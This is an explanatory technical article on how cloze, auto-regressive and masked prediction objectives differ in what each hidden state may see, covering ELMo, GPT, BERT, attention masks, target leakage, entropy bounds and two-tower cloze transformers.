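# Cloze, auto-regressive and masked prediction in language models: what each hidden state may see and what the model learns from it

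## Predicting parts of a text from the rest of it

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the words of a text. Most of its training is self-prediction, in which a program hides part of a text, the network guesses the hidden part from the rest, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make the right answer more probable. In the definition given in *Self-Supervised Learning*, a tutorial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the model "learns to predict a portion of the available data from the rest". Nobody has to label the text, because the hidden part is the right answer.

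In the sentence "the bank raised its rates", the word "bank" could mean a lender or the side of a river if only "the" is visible before it. The words "raised its rates" show that it means a lender. What a network can infer about "bank" therefore depends on which of the other four words it may use, and the common training methods differ in which words they allow.

*Spontaneous Emerging Preference in Two-tower Language Model* (He and Toyoizumi, 2022) compares three styles of self-prediction by their "token visibility", using a 2018 model as the example of each. Cloze prediction (ELMo) predicts each word from all the words on both sides of it. In "the bank raised its rates", it predicts "bank" from "the … raised its rates". Auto-regressive prediction (GPT) predicts each word from the words before it, so it predicts "bank" from "the" alone. Masked prediction (BERT) blanks out a random share of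 the words, mostly with the placeholder [MASK], and predicts them from the resulting text, such as "the [MASK] raised its [MASK]". The comparison takes up only two short paragraphs of a paper that is mainly about what two identical networks learn when they train together, so it leaves many details unexplained.

### Tokens, vectors and hidden states

Networks compute with numbers, so the first step is to cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) uses a simple scheme to split "I love the food here. It's amazing!" into ten tokens, separating "It" from "'s" and counting each punctuation mark as a token. "The bank raised its rates" has five tokens. A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens available to it. BERT's has about 30,000 entries.

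Each entry in the vocabulary has a vector, typically a list of several hundred numbers, learned in training. Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe have only this one vector per word, so "bank" has the same vector in "bank account" and "bank of the river", as *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) points out. A model can distinguish the two uses by giving the word a vector that depends on the sentence. Devlin's *Contextual Word Representations with BERT and Other Pre-trained Language Models* illustrates this with a vector for "bank" that starts 0.9, −0.2, 1.6 in "open a bank account" and −1.9, −0.4, 0.1 in "on the river bank".

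A network turns the fixed vector into the contextual one through a series of layers. Each layer takes the vector at every position in the text and computes a new one, mixing in information from other positions. The vector for one position at one layer is called a hidden state. After a layer or two, the hidden state for "bank" can contain information about "rates" if the network's design lets information pass from "rates" to "bank".

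An LSTM (long short-term memory network, a design from 1997) reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a memory vector. At each step it uses the current token's vector and the previous hidden state to compute gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. One set of gates scales down the old memory, another sets how much of the new token to add, and a third sets how much of the memory passes into the hidden state for that position. In "the bank raised its rates", information about "the" reaches "rates" only if it survives the updates at "bank", "raised" and "its". A left-to-right LSTM computes its state for "bank" before it reads "rates", so including information from "rates" requires a second LSTM that runs from the end of the sentence to the start.

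Self-attention, the central operation of the transformer, lets each position take information directly from other positions instead of through a relay. Researchers at Google developed the transformer, a network design, in 2017. Each layer computes three vectors from the current state at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of each position (multiply matching entries and add up), divides by the square root of the number of entries in each key, and converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The weights might be 0.35 for "rates", 0.30 for "bank" itself, 0.20 for "raised", 0.10 for "the" and 0.05 for "its". The layer then adds up the value vectors in those proportions, and a small network processes the sum at each position separately before the next layer repeats the process. Teaching slides from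 Rose-Hulman (2024), an engineering college in Indiana, show an example in which the vector for "it" at layer 6 draws heavily on the layer 5 vector for "animal", the noun to which "it" refers.

In this arrangement, a word can draw on a distant word as easily as on a nearby one. Devlin lists this as the transformer's first advantage over the LSTM. His second is that the transformer runs efficiently on modern chips, which can process all the words of many sequences together. The calculation itself ignores word order, so transformers add a position vector to each token's vector at the input. A designer can also block some of the connections with a table called an attention mask, which GPT uses to prevent each word from drawing on later ones.

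### From a hidden state to a loss

At the top layer the network has to turn a hidden state into a guess. Write h for the hidden state behind the prediction and x(t) for the vector of token t. The probability of t, in the form that He and Toyoizumi use for all three styles, is

p(t) = exp(x(t) · h) / Σₐ exp(x(a) · h)

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. This function is the softmax. It takes any list of scores and returns positive numbers that add up to 1, and it also produces the weights in self-attention.

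Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, the vectors have two entries, and the hidden state for the second position of the example is h = (2, 1).

| Token | Vector | Score | exp(score) | Probability | Loss if this is the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.1 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| shop | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.4 | 0.24 | 1.44 |
| river | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.7 | 0.09 | 2.44 |
| its | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 3.44 |

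The last column holds the cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy generally measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the correct distribution gives the target token a probability of 1, so the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave the target. The target is "bank", so the loss is −ln 0.64, or 0.44. Training adds up these losses over a huge number of targets and changes the network's parameters (all its adjustable numbers, including the token vectors) in small steps to lower the total. Xiao and Zhu note that for an auto-regressive model, this amounts to looking for the parameters that make the training text as a whole most probable.

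Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A model that gave each of the four tokens the same probability would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, on every target and so a perplexity of 4. Perplexity can therefore be read as the number of equally likely candidates that remain. The loss of 0.44 on "bank" corresponds to a perplexity of 1.55. But if the model produced the same four probabilities twice, and the right answer were "bank" once and "river" once, the low probability it gave "river" would raise the average loss to 1.44 and the perplexity to 4.2, slightly worse than if it had given all four tokens equal probability.

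Published perplexities are hard to compare across models. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.7 for ELMo, averaged over its two directions, and *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues) reports 18.4 for GPT. But ELMo's figure comes from a collection of sentences in shuffled order, and GPT's comes from whole books split into tokens that are often only pieces of words, so the difference is almost no evidence of which network is better. A model given the words on both sides of a missing word also has an easier task than one given only the words to its left, and that alone tends to lower its perplexity.

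### Pretraining, fine-tuning and frozen features

Researchers built these three models mainly for their hidden states, not to predict missing words. Devlin and Chang observed that most labelled datasets for a specific language task hold a few thousand or a few hundred thousand examples, while the web holds an enormous amount of unlabelled text. Training therefore has two stages. In pretraining, the network learns by self-prediction on raw text. Researchers then adapt it to the task using the available labelled examples.

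To sort travel reviews into positive, negative and neutral, one can add a small classifier that takes the pretrained network's hidden states as input and returns a probability for each label. Fine-tuning trains both the classifier and the network on labelled reviews. Alternatively, one can freeze the network and train only the classifier. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, call this approach feature-based because the hidden states serve as ready-made features for another model. ELMo used this approach, whereas GPT and BERT relied chiefly on fine-tuning.

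Both approaches improved results. When Peters and colleagues added ELMo's frozen vectors to an existing question-answering system, its score rose from 81.1 to 85.8 out of 100 on SQuAD, a test in which each answer is a stretch of a given Wikipedia paragraph. Fine-tuning also takes little computation compared with pretraining. GPT needed about three passes over the labelled data for most tasks, and Devlin and colleagues reported that any of their results could be reproduced from the pretrained BERT in at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors. Frozen features allow a more direct comparison of what different training objectives put into the hidden states, because fine-tuning can make up for some of what pretraining left out.

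Large auto-regressive models have since made a third method possible, prompting, which changes no parameters. The user writes the task as a text whose continuation is the answer. Xiao and Zhu append "I'm" to a favourable restaurant comment and count a continuation such as "happy" or "glad" as a positive verdict. If the prompt also includes a few solved examples, the technique is called in-context learning.

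### From a readability test to three language models

Wilson L. Taylor coined the word "cloze" in 1953, after the principle of closure in Gestalt psychology, by which people mentally complete an unfinished shape. He wanted a better measure of readability than the formulas of the day, which relied on features such as sentence length and the number of short words. Špetla and Foltýnek (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing*. The tester takes a passage of around 300 words, often leaves the first and last sentences intact, and replaces every fifth, seventh or twelfth word in between with a blank of fixed length. Readers fill in the blanks, and only the original word counts as correct. The tester judges a passage more readable when readers restore more of the missing words.

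Taylor soon proposed the same test as a measure of the reader's comprehension. John B. Carroll objected in 1971 that scores depended on redundancy in the immediate context, and that readers could fill in some blanks correctly even in meaningless text if it had the right grammatical cues. Špetla and Foltýnek count at least 16 studies in their sample that tested whether correct answers draw on anything beyond the sentence, and all but three found that they do. Carroll's objection applies equally to a network, which may achieve a low loss in large part by using grammar and the nearest few words.

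Three influential pretrained models released in 2018 were trained to guess missing words. In February the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models), built from LSTMs that run in both directions. OpenAI followed in June with GPT, a left-to-right transformer that beat the best earlier results on 9 of the 12 tasks it was tested on. In October Google released BERT, a transformer trained by masked prediction, which set new records on 11 tasks.

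Devlin and colleagues say that Taylor's test inspired masked prediction, and that other researchers often call masked prediction a cloze task. In a second sense, used by He and Toyoizumi, "cloze" means that only the predicted token is missing and everything on both sides of it is available. Their example is ELMo, although the two LSTMs that Peters and colleagues trained each predict from one side only.

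## What a hidden state may see, and how a word leaks into its own prediction

ELMo can still serve as the example of cloze prediction because "visible" has more than one meaning. Its final vector for "bank" combines the states of both LSTMs, so it depends on the whole sentence. But during training, one LSTM predicts "bank" from "the" and the other predicts it from "raised its rates". An exact comparison must distinguish which input tokens can reach a hidden state, which tokens a prediction may depend on, and which positions count towards the loss.

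### Three meanings of visibility

The table gives the answers to these questions for "bank", the second token of "the bank raised its rates". The answers apply when every text begins with a start symbol, which gives an auto-regressive model something to predict "the" from.

| Objective | Tokens that reach the top state at "bank" | Tokens behind the prediction of "bank" | Tokens scored |
|---|---|---|---|
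| Cloze | the, raised, its, rates | the, raised, its, rates | all five |
| Two-direction (ELMo) | all five, after the two states are joined | "the" in one model, "raised its rates" in the other | all five, twice |
| Auto-regressive (GPT) | the, bank | the | all five |
| Masked (BERT), with the input "the [MASK] raised its [MASK]" | the, raised, its | the, raised, its | bank, rates |

In the auto-regressive row, the state at "bank" contains "bank", but the model predicts "bank" from the state one position earlier. In the masked row, the state also receives the two [MASK] symbols, which only mark where words are missing.

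The masked row applies only during training. When the trained network runs on an intact sentence, all five words reach every state, including the state at "bank". *Fast and Accurate Deep Bidirectional Language Representations for Unsupervised Learning* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) argues that this hurts performance when the network is used without fine-tuning, because masked prediction trains it very little on intact tokens.

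A designer can choose which tokens a prediction may use independently of which predictions count towards the loss. UniLM, a transformer from Microsoft, is trained on left-to-right prediction in texts that contain [MASK] symbols. *Unified Language Model Pre-training for Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the third of four tokens is masked, and the prediction uses the first two tokens and the [MASK] itself but not the fourth. This objective combines the one-sided context of GPT with BERT's practice of counting only the masked tokens in the loss.

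### The attention masks as grids

The grids below show three attention masks for a single layer. A 1 means that the row's position may attend to the column's position.

```
            Causal        Bidirectional   Own position blocked
            1 2 3 4 5     1 2 3 4 5       1 2 3 4 5
1 the       1 0 0 0 0     1 1 1 1 1       0 1 1 1 1
2 bank      1 1 0 0 0     1 1 1 1 1       1 0 1 1 1
3 raised    1 1 1 0 0     1 1 1 1 1       1 1 0 1 1
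4 its       1 1 1 1 0     1 1 1 1 1       1 1 1 0 1
5 rates     1 1 1 1 1     1 1 1 1 1       1 1 1 1 0
```

Dong and colleagues write the same information as a table of zeros and minus infinities, which the layer adds to its scores before the softmax. Adding zero leaves a score unchanged, while adding minus infinity makes its exponential 0, so a blocked position gets no weight and the other weights grow in proportion to sum to 1. In the earlier example, the weights for "bank" were 0.10 on "the", 0.30 on itself and 0.60 on later words. A causal mask leaves only "the" and "bank", with weights of 0.25 and 0.75.

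GPT uses the causal grid, and BERT uses the bidirectional one. The bidirectional grid blocks nothing, so BERT relies on the [MASK] in the input to keep "bank" out of its own prediction. The grid on the right, which lets every word draw on all the others but not on itself, fails for cloze prediction once the network has two or more layers.

### Which state predicts which word

Researchers number the states of auto-regressive models in two ways, which are easy to mistake for a difference between models. He and Toyoizumi write the GPT state for position i as a function of tokens 1 to i−1, as do Shin and colleagues. In the more usual convention, which Xiao and Zhu follow, the network at position i has read tokens 1 to i and predicts token i+1.

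| Last token read | Usual number of the state | Number in He and Toyoizumi | Token predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| start symbol | 0 | 1 | the |
| the | 1 | 2 | bank |
| bank | 2 | 3 | raised |
| raised | 3 | 4 | its |
| its | 4 | 5 | rates |

The usual convention numbers a state by the last input token, while He and Toyoizumi number it by the output token. The computation is the same. He and Toyoizumi ran a standard implementation of GPT-2 and note that the shift by one position happens inside it. The numbering matters when using GPT's vector for "bank" as a feature, because state 2 in the usual numbering contains "the bank" and is trained to predict "raised", while state 2 in He and Toyoizumi's numbering contains only "the".

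Their formula for BERT also needs correcting, because it lists all the tokens, 1 to n, as visible when the model predicts token i. Read literally, this means the model sees the token it has to predict. Their definition of the hidden state, a few lines earlier, correctly puts the vector of [MASK] at position i, but it shows only one masked position. In "the [MASK] raised its [MASK]", the model has to predict "bank" without seeing "rates" either. Only the unmasked tokens are visible context for a masked prediction, and "all tokens" is correct only as a description of the attention mask.

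### How "bank" returns to its own position

A leak is any path by which the target influences its own prediction. Suppose a network has two layers of self-attention in which no position can attend to itself, as in the right-hand grid. It has to predict all five words of the intact sentence at once, each from the top-layer state at its own position.

After layer 1 all is well at "bank", whose state is a function of "the", "raised", "its" and "rates". But the layer has updated the other positions at the same time:

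state 1 of "raised" = f("the", "bank", "its", "rates")

Layer 2 then computes the new state at "bank" from the layer 1 states at the other four positions:

state 2 of "bank" = g(state 1 of "the", state 1 of "raised", state 1 of "its", state 1 of "rates")

The layer 1 state of "raised" contains "bank", so the layer 2 state of "bank" contains it too. The same happens through "The", "its" and "rates", so blocking the diagonal removes the direct path but leaves four indirect ones.

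Training will lead the network to use these leaks, because copying is the easiest way to reach a low loss. In layer 1, each position could copy the token vector of its left neighbour, with the first position copying from the last. In layer 2, each position could copy from its right neighbour, with the last copying from the first. Each word's vector is then back at its original position, so the network predicts the word with near certainty. This copying also works on a random string of words, so the network need not have learned anything about English.

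Devlin and colleagues wrote that they used masking because bidirectional conditioning would otherwise let each word indirectly "see itself" in a multi-layered network. Shin and colleagues add that one layer is enough if the network has residual connections, as transformers normally do. These connections add the input at each position to the output at that position, so the vector of "bank" reaches the state at "bank" without attention, and blocking the diagonal "becomes meaningless".

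### Ways to stop the leak

A causal mask prevents this leak at any depth. Every mask entry above the diagonal is 0, so information can only stay at its position or move to a later one, and "bank" never reaches the state at "the". That state can therefore safely predict "bank", but it also has no access to the later words "raised its rates".

One can instead train a left-to-right and a right-to-left network and keep them separate until the end, as ELMo does. If they exchanged states after layer 1, the left-to-right network would receive information about "bank" from the right-to-left network at the position of "the", where it has to predict "bank".

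The remaining solution is to remove the target from the input. If [MASK] replaces "bank", attention can run in both directions through every layer, because no position holds the word. But one pass through the network predicts only the masked words. To get a state for every word of a 20-word sentence, each computed without that word, one has to mask and run the network 20 times.

Shin and colleagues found a way to do this in one pass by removing the target inside the network. Their model keeps the blocked diagonal but takes the keys and values in every layer from the original token and position vectors, never from the states of the layer below. Only the queries change from layer to layer. The query for "bank" starts as the vector for position 2, with no word in it. At each layer it collects information from the original vectors for "the", "raised", "its" and "rates", so "bank" cannot leak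 back through an updated state of "raised". For a sentence of 20 words this took 9.85 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, against about 125 for a masked model of the same size. However, the prediction for "bank" can never use a state of "its" that already includes information from "rates", and such combined states are much of what the upper layers of a transformer normally work with.

Downey, Xia and colleagues independently arrived at a similar design in *A Masked Segmental Language Model for Unsupervised Natural Language Segmentation* (2021). Their model predicts whole stretches of characters from the surrounding text, and it too takes keys and values from the original input to stop information leaking "from under the mask". The 2019 model XLNet prevents this leak with a second set of states that never contain the word at their own position.

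### Why losses from different objectives are not comparable

Even a model with exactly the right probabilities has some loss, because text is not fully predictable. This minimum loss is the conditional entropy, written H(target | context). Adding a word to the context can lower it but cannot raise it, since an ideal predictor could ignore the added word.

The entropy of a whole text, H(X₁, …, Xₙ), is the average of minus the logarithm of the text's probability. That probability is the product of the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

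H(X₁, …, Xₙ) = H(X₁) + H(X₂ | X₁) + … + H(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

The right-hand side is the lowest total loss that an auto-regressive model can reach, so its losses at best add up to exactly the entropy of the text. In cloze prediction every token has the same left context plus everything to the right. Each term is therefore at most as large as its auto-regressive counterpart, which gives

H(X₁ | all others) + … + H(Xₙ | all others) ≤ H(X₁, …, Xₙ)

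*The information lost in erasures* (Verdú and Weissman) calls the left-hand side the erasure entropy. *Information Inequalities for Joint Distributions, with Interpretations and Applications* (Madiman and Tetali, 2009) derives the inequality as a simple case of a larger family. The two sides are equal only if all the tokens are independent, in which case context doesn't help any model.

Auto-regressive and cloze losses can differ greatly even when both models are perfect and the source is the same. In an endless string of the letters A and B where each letter repeats the one before it with probability 0.9, a perfect auto-regressive model has a loss of 0.325 per letter (perplexity 1.38). For a source like this, in which only the last letter matters, a formula quoted in *Erasure entropies and Gibbs measures* (van Enter and Verbitskiy, 2010) gives the cloze loss as twice that figure minus the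 loss of predicting two letters ahead. This is 2 × 0.325 − 0.471, or 0.179 (perplexity 1.20).

Cloze loss also depends on how the text is written down. If every letter is doubled, so that "the" becomes "tthhee", an auto-regressive model has the same loss as before on the first copy of each letter and none on the second, so its total does not change. A cloze model can always see a copy of the missing letter next to it, so its total falls to zero. Van Enter and Verbitskiy cite a much more general theorem by Ornstein and Weiss. Under mild conditions, any source with a finite alphabet has a reversible recoding in which each symbol can be inferred with certainty from the symbols on both sides of it. Something similar probably happens on a small scale when a tokenizer splits a rare word into pieces, because the visible pieces help the model predict the missing one.

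Masked prediction uses a subset of the cloze context, so its attainable loss on a given target is at least as high as the cloze loss. It has no fixed rank relative to auto-regressive prediction. With "the [MASK] raised its [MASK]" as input, a masked model has more context for predicting "bank" than an auto-regressive model does, but less for predicting "rates", because the auto-regressive model can use "bank".

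*Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (Torroba Hennigen and Kim, 2023) shows how much one missing neighbour matters. The paper tested the smaller BERT on 1,000 examples from a set of one-sentence news summaries. Perplexity per token was 4.9 with one token masked, 6.1 with two tokens masked at random places in the sentence, and 39.3 with two adjacent tokens masked.

Devlin and colleagues report masked perplexities ranging from 5.84 for a three-layer BERT to 3.23 for their largest. These models all perform the same task, so the bigger ones are better at predicting masked words, but their perplexities are not comparable with GPT's perplexity of 18.4.

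### Two bits that always agree

A model can reach a low cloze loss without learning how often each text occurs. Suppose that every text consists of two bits that always agree, so that only 00 and 11 occur. Each bit determines the other, so cloze prediction can reach a loss of zero whatever the frequencies of 00 and 11.

| Probability of 00 | Probability of 11 | Auto-regressive loss, first bit + second bit | Cloze loss, first bit + second bit |
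|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.33 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.06 + 0 | 0 + 0 |

The correct cloze answers are the same in all three rows, so training on them cannot teach the model the odds of 00 against 11. An auto-regressive model has to learn those odds to predict the first bit. Similarly, if every text read either "Hong Kong" or "Buenos Aires", a cloze model would complete both names perfectly without learning which is more common.

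Multiplying a text's cloze probabilities does not give the probability of the text either. In this example, the product is 1 for both 00 and 11, which add up to 2, but the probabilities of all texts must add up to 1. Statisticians call this product the pseudo-likelihood. McAllester (2022), in *Masked Language Modeling (MLM) Gibbs Sampling and Pseudo-Likelihood*, points out that a masked model maximizes it when each text has a single mask.

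McAllester also gives a condition under which only one distribution over texts fits the cloze probabilities. Suppose we repeatedly pick a random position in a text and replace its token with one drawn from the cloze probabilities. The condition is that this process can eventually lead from any text to any other. The two-bit example fails this condition because, starting from 00, the visible 0 always forces the other bit to be 0, so the process never reaches 11.

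The condition holds if every sequence has some positive probability. Let 00 have probability 0.72, 11 have 0.24, and the mixed texts 01 and 10 have 0.02 each. One can now go from 11 to 01 to 00 by changing one bit at a time, and the cloze probabilities give the odds for each change. When the second bit is 1, the first is 0 with probability 1/13 and 1 with probability 12/13, which makes the odds 1 to 12. When the first bit is 0, the second is 0 with probability 36/37, and the odds are 36 to 1. Multiplying them gives

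P(00) / P(11) = 1/12 × 36 = 3

which is indeed 0.72 / 0.24. The same procedure works for texts of any length. Brooks, Calef and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Probabilistically-Sound Beam Search with Masked Language Models*, state it as the Hammersley–Clifford–Besag theorem, with positive probability for every sequence as its premise. *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2008) recounts that Hammersley and Clifford disliked this premise and tried to do without it, until their own graduate student published a counter-example in 1974.

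So exact cloze probabilities can determine the whole distribution, but the information needed to do so is in the probabilities of rare cases. Suppose a model puts the chance of a 1 after a first bit of 0 at 1/73 instead of 1/37. Its average loss on the second bit rises by only about 0.004, but the odds of 00 against 11 computed from its predictions double from 3 to 6. Training on a finite amount of text does little to correct an error of that size.

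A trained network's cloze probabilities also need not be consistent with one another. The network estimates each one separately, and there may be no distribution over texts that agrees with all of them. Torroba Hennigen and Kim tested this with pairs of missing words. They used the theorem to construct a joint distribution of the two words from BERT's cloze probabilities. If those probabilities were consistent, the joint distribution would reproduce them, but it did not. For adjacent words in the news summaries, it had a perplexity of 174, far worse than the 39.3 that BERT gets when it predicts the two words independently. When they searched instead for the joint distribution whose cloze probabilities come closest to BERT's, the perplexity fell to 8.4. BERT's cloze probabilities therefore contain a good deal of information about which words go together, even though they are inconsistent.

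## Cloze prediction and what ELMo really trains

Cloze prediction takes every token of a text as a target and predicts it from all the others. For a text x₁, …, xₙ the loss is

L(cloze) = − Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ)

Each term contains a single probability that depends on the words on both sides. In "the bank raised its rates", the model has to combine "the" with "raised its rates" to give one probability for "bank". He and Toyoizumi use ELMo as their example of this objective and train their own version of ELMo on it, but the ELMo released in 2018 was not trained this way.

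### ELMo adds two one-sided losses

Peters and colleagues trained ELMo to minimize

L(ELMo) = − Σₖ [ log p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁) + log p(xₖ | xₖ₊₁, …, xₙ) ]

The left-to-right LSTM supplies the first probability and the right-to-left LSTM supplies the second. Suppose the first LSTM sees only "the" and gives "bank" a probability of 0.001, while the second sees only "raised its rates" and gives it 0.05. The loss on "bank" is then 6.9 + 3.0, or 9.9. A model that used both sides together could predict "bank" better than either LSTM, because "the" rules out names such as "Barclays" that fit the words on the right. ELMo's loss does not reward combining the two sides.

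The two LSTMs share their token vectors and softmax but are otherwise trained separately. The lowest loss each can reach is the same, because the entropy of a text can be split into one term per token starting from either end. Peters and colleagues found nearly equal perplexities in the two directions, with right-to-left slightly lower.

ELMo combines the two sides only when someone uses its hidden states as features. The left-to-right state at "bank" is computed from "the bank" and trained to predict "raised". The right-to-left state at "bank" is computed from "rates its raised bank" and trained to predict "the". ELMo joins these two states end to end, so the resulting vector encodes "bank" twice. This is harmless because there is no hidden target to leak at this stage.

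ELMo has two LSTM layers, and below them a vector for each word that doesn't depend on context. The final feature for position k is a weighted sum over these three levels:

ELMo(k) = γ × (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

The weights s are positive and add up to 1, and γ scales the whole vector. The system that uses the features learns the three weights and γ from its own labelled examples. On the SQuAD development set, a system without ELMo scored 80.8. Adding only ELMo's top layer raised the score to 84.7, and adding the weighted sum instead raised it to 85.2.

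### Earlier and later models that predict from both sides

Two years before ELMo, *context2vec* (Melamud, Goldberger and Dagan, 2016) used both sides of the context jointly to predict a word. Like ELMo, it ran one LSTM from each end of the sentence, but it stopped both just before the target. For "John [submitted] a paper", one LSTM reads "John" and the other reads "paper a". The model joins the two resulting states and passes them through a small network with one hidden layer, which outputs a vector c for the whole context. Training moves c towards the vector of "submitted".

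context2vec does not use a softmax over the vocabulary. It uses negative sampling, a cheaper method in which the model learns to tell the real target from ten randomly drawn words. For a target t and random words t₁, …, t₁₀, training maximizes

log σ(t · c) + Σᵢ log σ(−tᵢ · c)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With ideal training, t · c equals log [p(t | c) / q(t)] minus a constant, where q(t) is the probability of drawing t as a random word. The score therefore measures how much more likely the context makes a word than the random draw does. One can recover the cloze probabilities by multiplying exp(t · c) by q(t) and rescaling, but the raw ranking favours rare words when q follows word frequency closely. For "John was [ ] last year", the top candidates were "born", "late" and "married" when q was nearly flat, and "starstruck", "goal-less" and "unwed" when q matched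 the actual frequencies.

Melamud and colleagues' model used distant words on both sides of the blank. For "This [ ] is due", its best candidates were "item" and "fact-sheet". When the sentence continued "not just to mere luck but to outstanding work and dedication", its best candidates were "award" and "prize". On 1,040 sentences with one missing word and five options, the model got 65.1% right, compared with 58.9% for the best earlier system and 49.7% for a plain average of word vectors.

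He and Toyoizumi built their ELMo in a similar way. They shifted one LSTM's input one position to the right and the other's one position to the left, so that neither had read "bank" when the model predicted it. They then joined the two states and applied a softmax, which gives one probability and one loss per word. So "ELMo-style cloze" can mean a model that makes each prediction from one side only, or one that uses both sides together.

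The phrase "two-tower" is ambiguous too. He and Toyoizumi use it for two identical models running side by side. In the ELMo case, each of those models already contains an LSTM for each direction. In the work described next, a tower is a stack of transformer layers that runs in one direction.

### A transformer with two towers

*Cloze-driven Pretraining of Self-attention Networks* (Baevski, Edunov and colleagues, 2019) applied joint cloze prediction to transformers at about the time BERT appeared. The model's forward tower uses a causal mask, and its backward tower uses a mask that lets each position attend only to itself and later positions. At position i, the forward tower's top-layer state F(i) therefore depends on tokens 1 to i, and the backward tower's top-layer state B(i) depends on tokens i to n.

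One further attention layer, the combination layer, brings the towers together. To predict token i it may attend to

F(1), …, F(i−1) and B(i+1), …, B(n)

To predict token i, the model uses forward states from before i and backward states from after it, so none of them contains information about token i. In "the bank raised its rates", the states available for predicting "bank" are the forward state at "the", the backward states at "raised", "its" and "rates", and the states at the markers around the text. The attention query combines the two nearest states, F(i−1) and B(i+1), which the smaller model adds and the larger models concatenate. A feed-forward network and a softmax then produce the prediction. One pass predicts every token, so every token contributes to the loss.

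A second combination layer of the same kind would leak the target word. The first layer's output at "the" already depends on "bank", so if the second layer attended to that output when predicting "bank", the prediction would depend on the word itself.

For fine-tuning, Baevski and colleagues removed the mask from the combination layer, so that it could attend to all forward and backward states, including those that contain the current word. This helped with labeling each word as a person, a place or neither, which requires seeing the word itself, and also with classifying whole sentences. Removing the masks inside the towers did not work well. Unmasking the combination layer creates a mismatch like the one in BERT, where [MASK] symbols appear in pretraining but not in fine-tuning. In both cases, fine-tuning exposes the network to a pattern of visible words that was rare or absent in pretraining.

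The best of these models averaged 78.6 on the test sets of GLUE, a collection of sentence-understanding tasks, compared with 75.2 for GPT and 81.9 for the larger BERT. On recognizing names in news text, the two-tower model scored 93.5 and the larger BERT 92.8. These results are old, and the models also differed in size and training text. More useful evidence comes from an experiment in which Baevski and colleagues changed the loss but kept the towers and the training text the same.

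| Pretraining loss | GLUE development average | Judging grammar (CoLA) | Matching questions to answers (QNLI) | Entailment (RTE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint cloze | 80.9 | 55.1 | 86.5 | 66.4 |
| Separate directions, as in ELMo | 79.3 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 66.4 |
| Both losses together | 80.4 | 52.6 | 86.1 | 65.5 |

Joint prediction scores 1.6 points higher than predicting in separate directions. By comparison, training the joint model on 32 times as much text (18 billion tokens instead of 562 million) raised its average by 1.4 points. The grammar task alone accounts for 40% of the 1.6-point gain, and the entailment task in the table shows no gain.

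The comparison also changes the architecture. The model with separate directions has no combination layer, so it has to learn how to combine the two towers during fine-tuning, from a small labelled dataset. This may account for some of the 1.6 points. The model trained on both losses keeps the layer, but its average is still 0.5 points below that of the pure cloze model. Baevski and colleagues suspect that one-sided prediction is too different from cloze prediction for the two to help each other. However, the difference is small, and they don't report how much scores vary between training runs.

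### Why perplexity does not settle the comparison

The cloze model reached a perplexity of about 4, while the separate forward and backward directions had 27 to 30, which correspond to average losses of about 1.4 and 3.3 to 3.4 per token. This large gap is not evidence that the cloze network has learned more, because extra context lowers the loss even of a perfect predictor.

Perplexity is more informative when the models being compared have the same task. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) trained four networks with ELMo's objective, the sum of the forward and backward losses, which also shows that the objective doesn't depend on LSTMs. They then used the frozen states as features for MultiNLI, where a system must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

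| Network in each direction | Perplexity | MultiNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 4 layers | 37.5 | 80.1 |
| LSTM, 2 layers | 39.7 | 79.6 |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 40.7 | 79.4 |
| Convolutional network, 16 layers | 44.5 | 78.3 |

Here lower perplexity goes with higher accuracy throughout. On recognizing names, the order was less regular.

Downey and colleagues trained two versions of a transformer to divide unspaced Chinese text into words, one using context on both sides and one using only context on the left. The left-only version had a loss 0.11 to 0.23 bits per character higher, but it divided the text about equally well.

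### What late merging cannot do

Joining two one-way states just before the softmax has a precise limitation. Let l be the state computed from the words on the left and r the state computed from the words on the right. The softmax compares the joined state with a vector for each token t, and that vector has a part u(t) that multiplies l and a part v(t) that multiplies r. The score of t is therefore

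score(t) = u(t) · l + v(t) · r

This is the sum of two terms, one that depends only on the left context and one that depends only on the right, so no term depends on both.

Suppose that in sentences of the form "Ann said yes, ___ Bob said no", the missing word is "and" if the two answers agree and "but" if they differ. The score of "and" minus the score of "but" is again the sum of a left part, A, and a right part, B.

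| Ann | Bob | Missing word | Score of "and" minus score of "but" | Required sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | and | A(yes) + B(yes) | positive |
| no | no | and | A(no) + B(no) | positive |
| yes | no | but | A(yes) + B(no) | negative |
| no | yes | but | A(no) + B(yes) | negative |

Adding the top two rows gives A(yes) + A(no) + B(yes) + B(no), which must be positive. Adding the bottom two rows gives the same sum, which must be negative. No choice of A and B can satisfy both, so no model of this form gets all four cases right. The proof does not depend on how the model computes l and r, so larger or deeper towers do not help.

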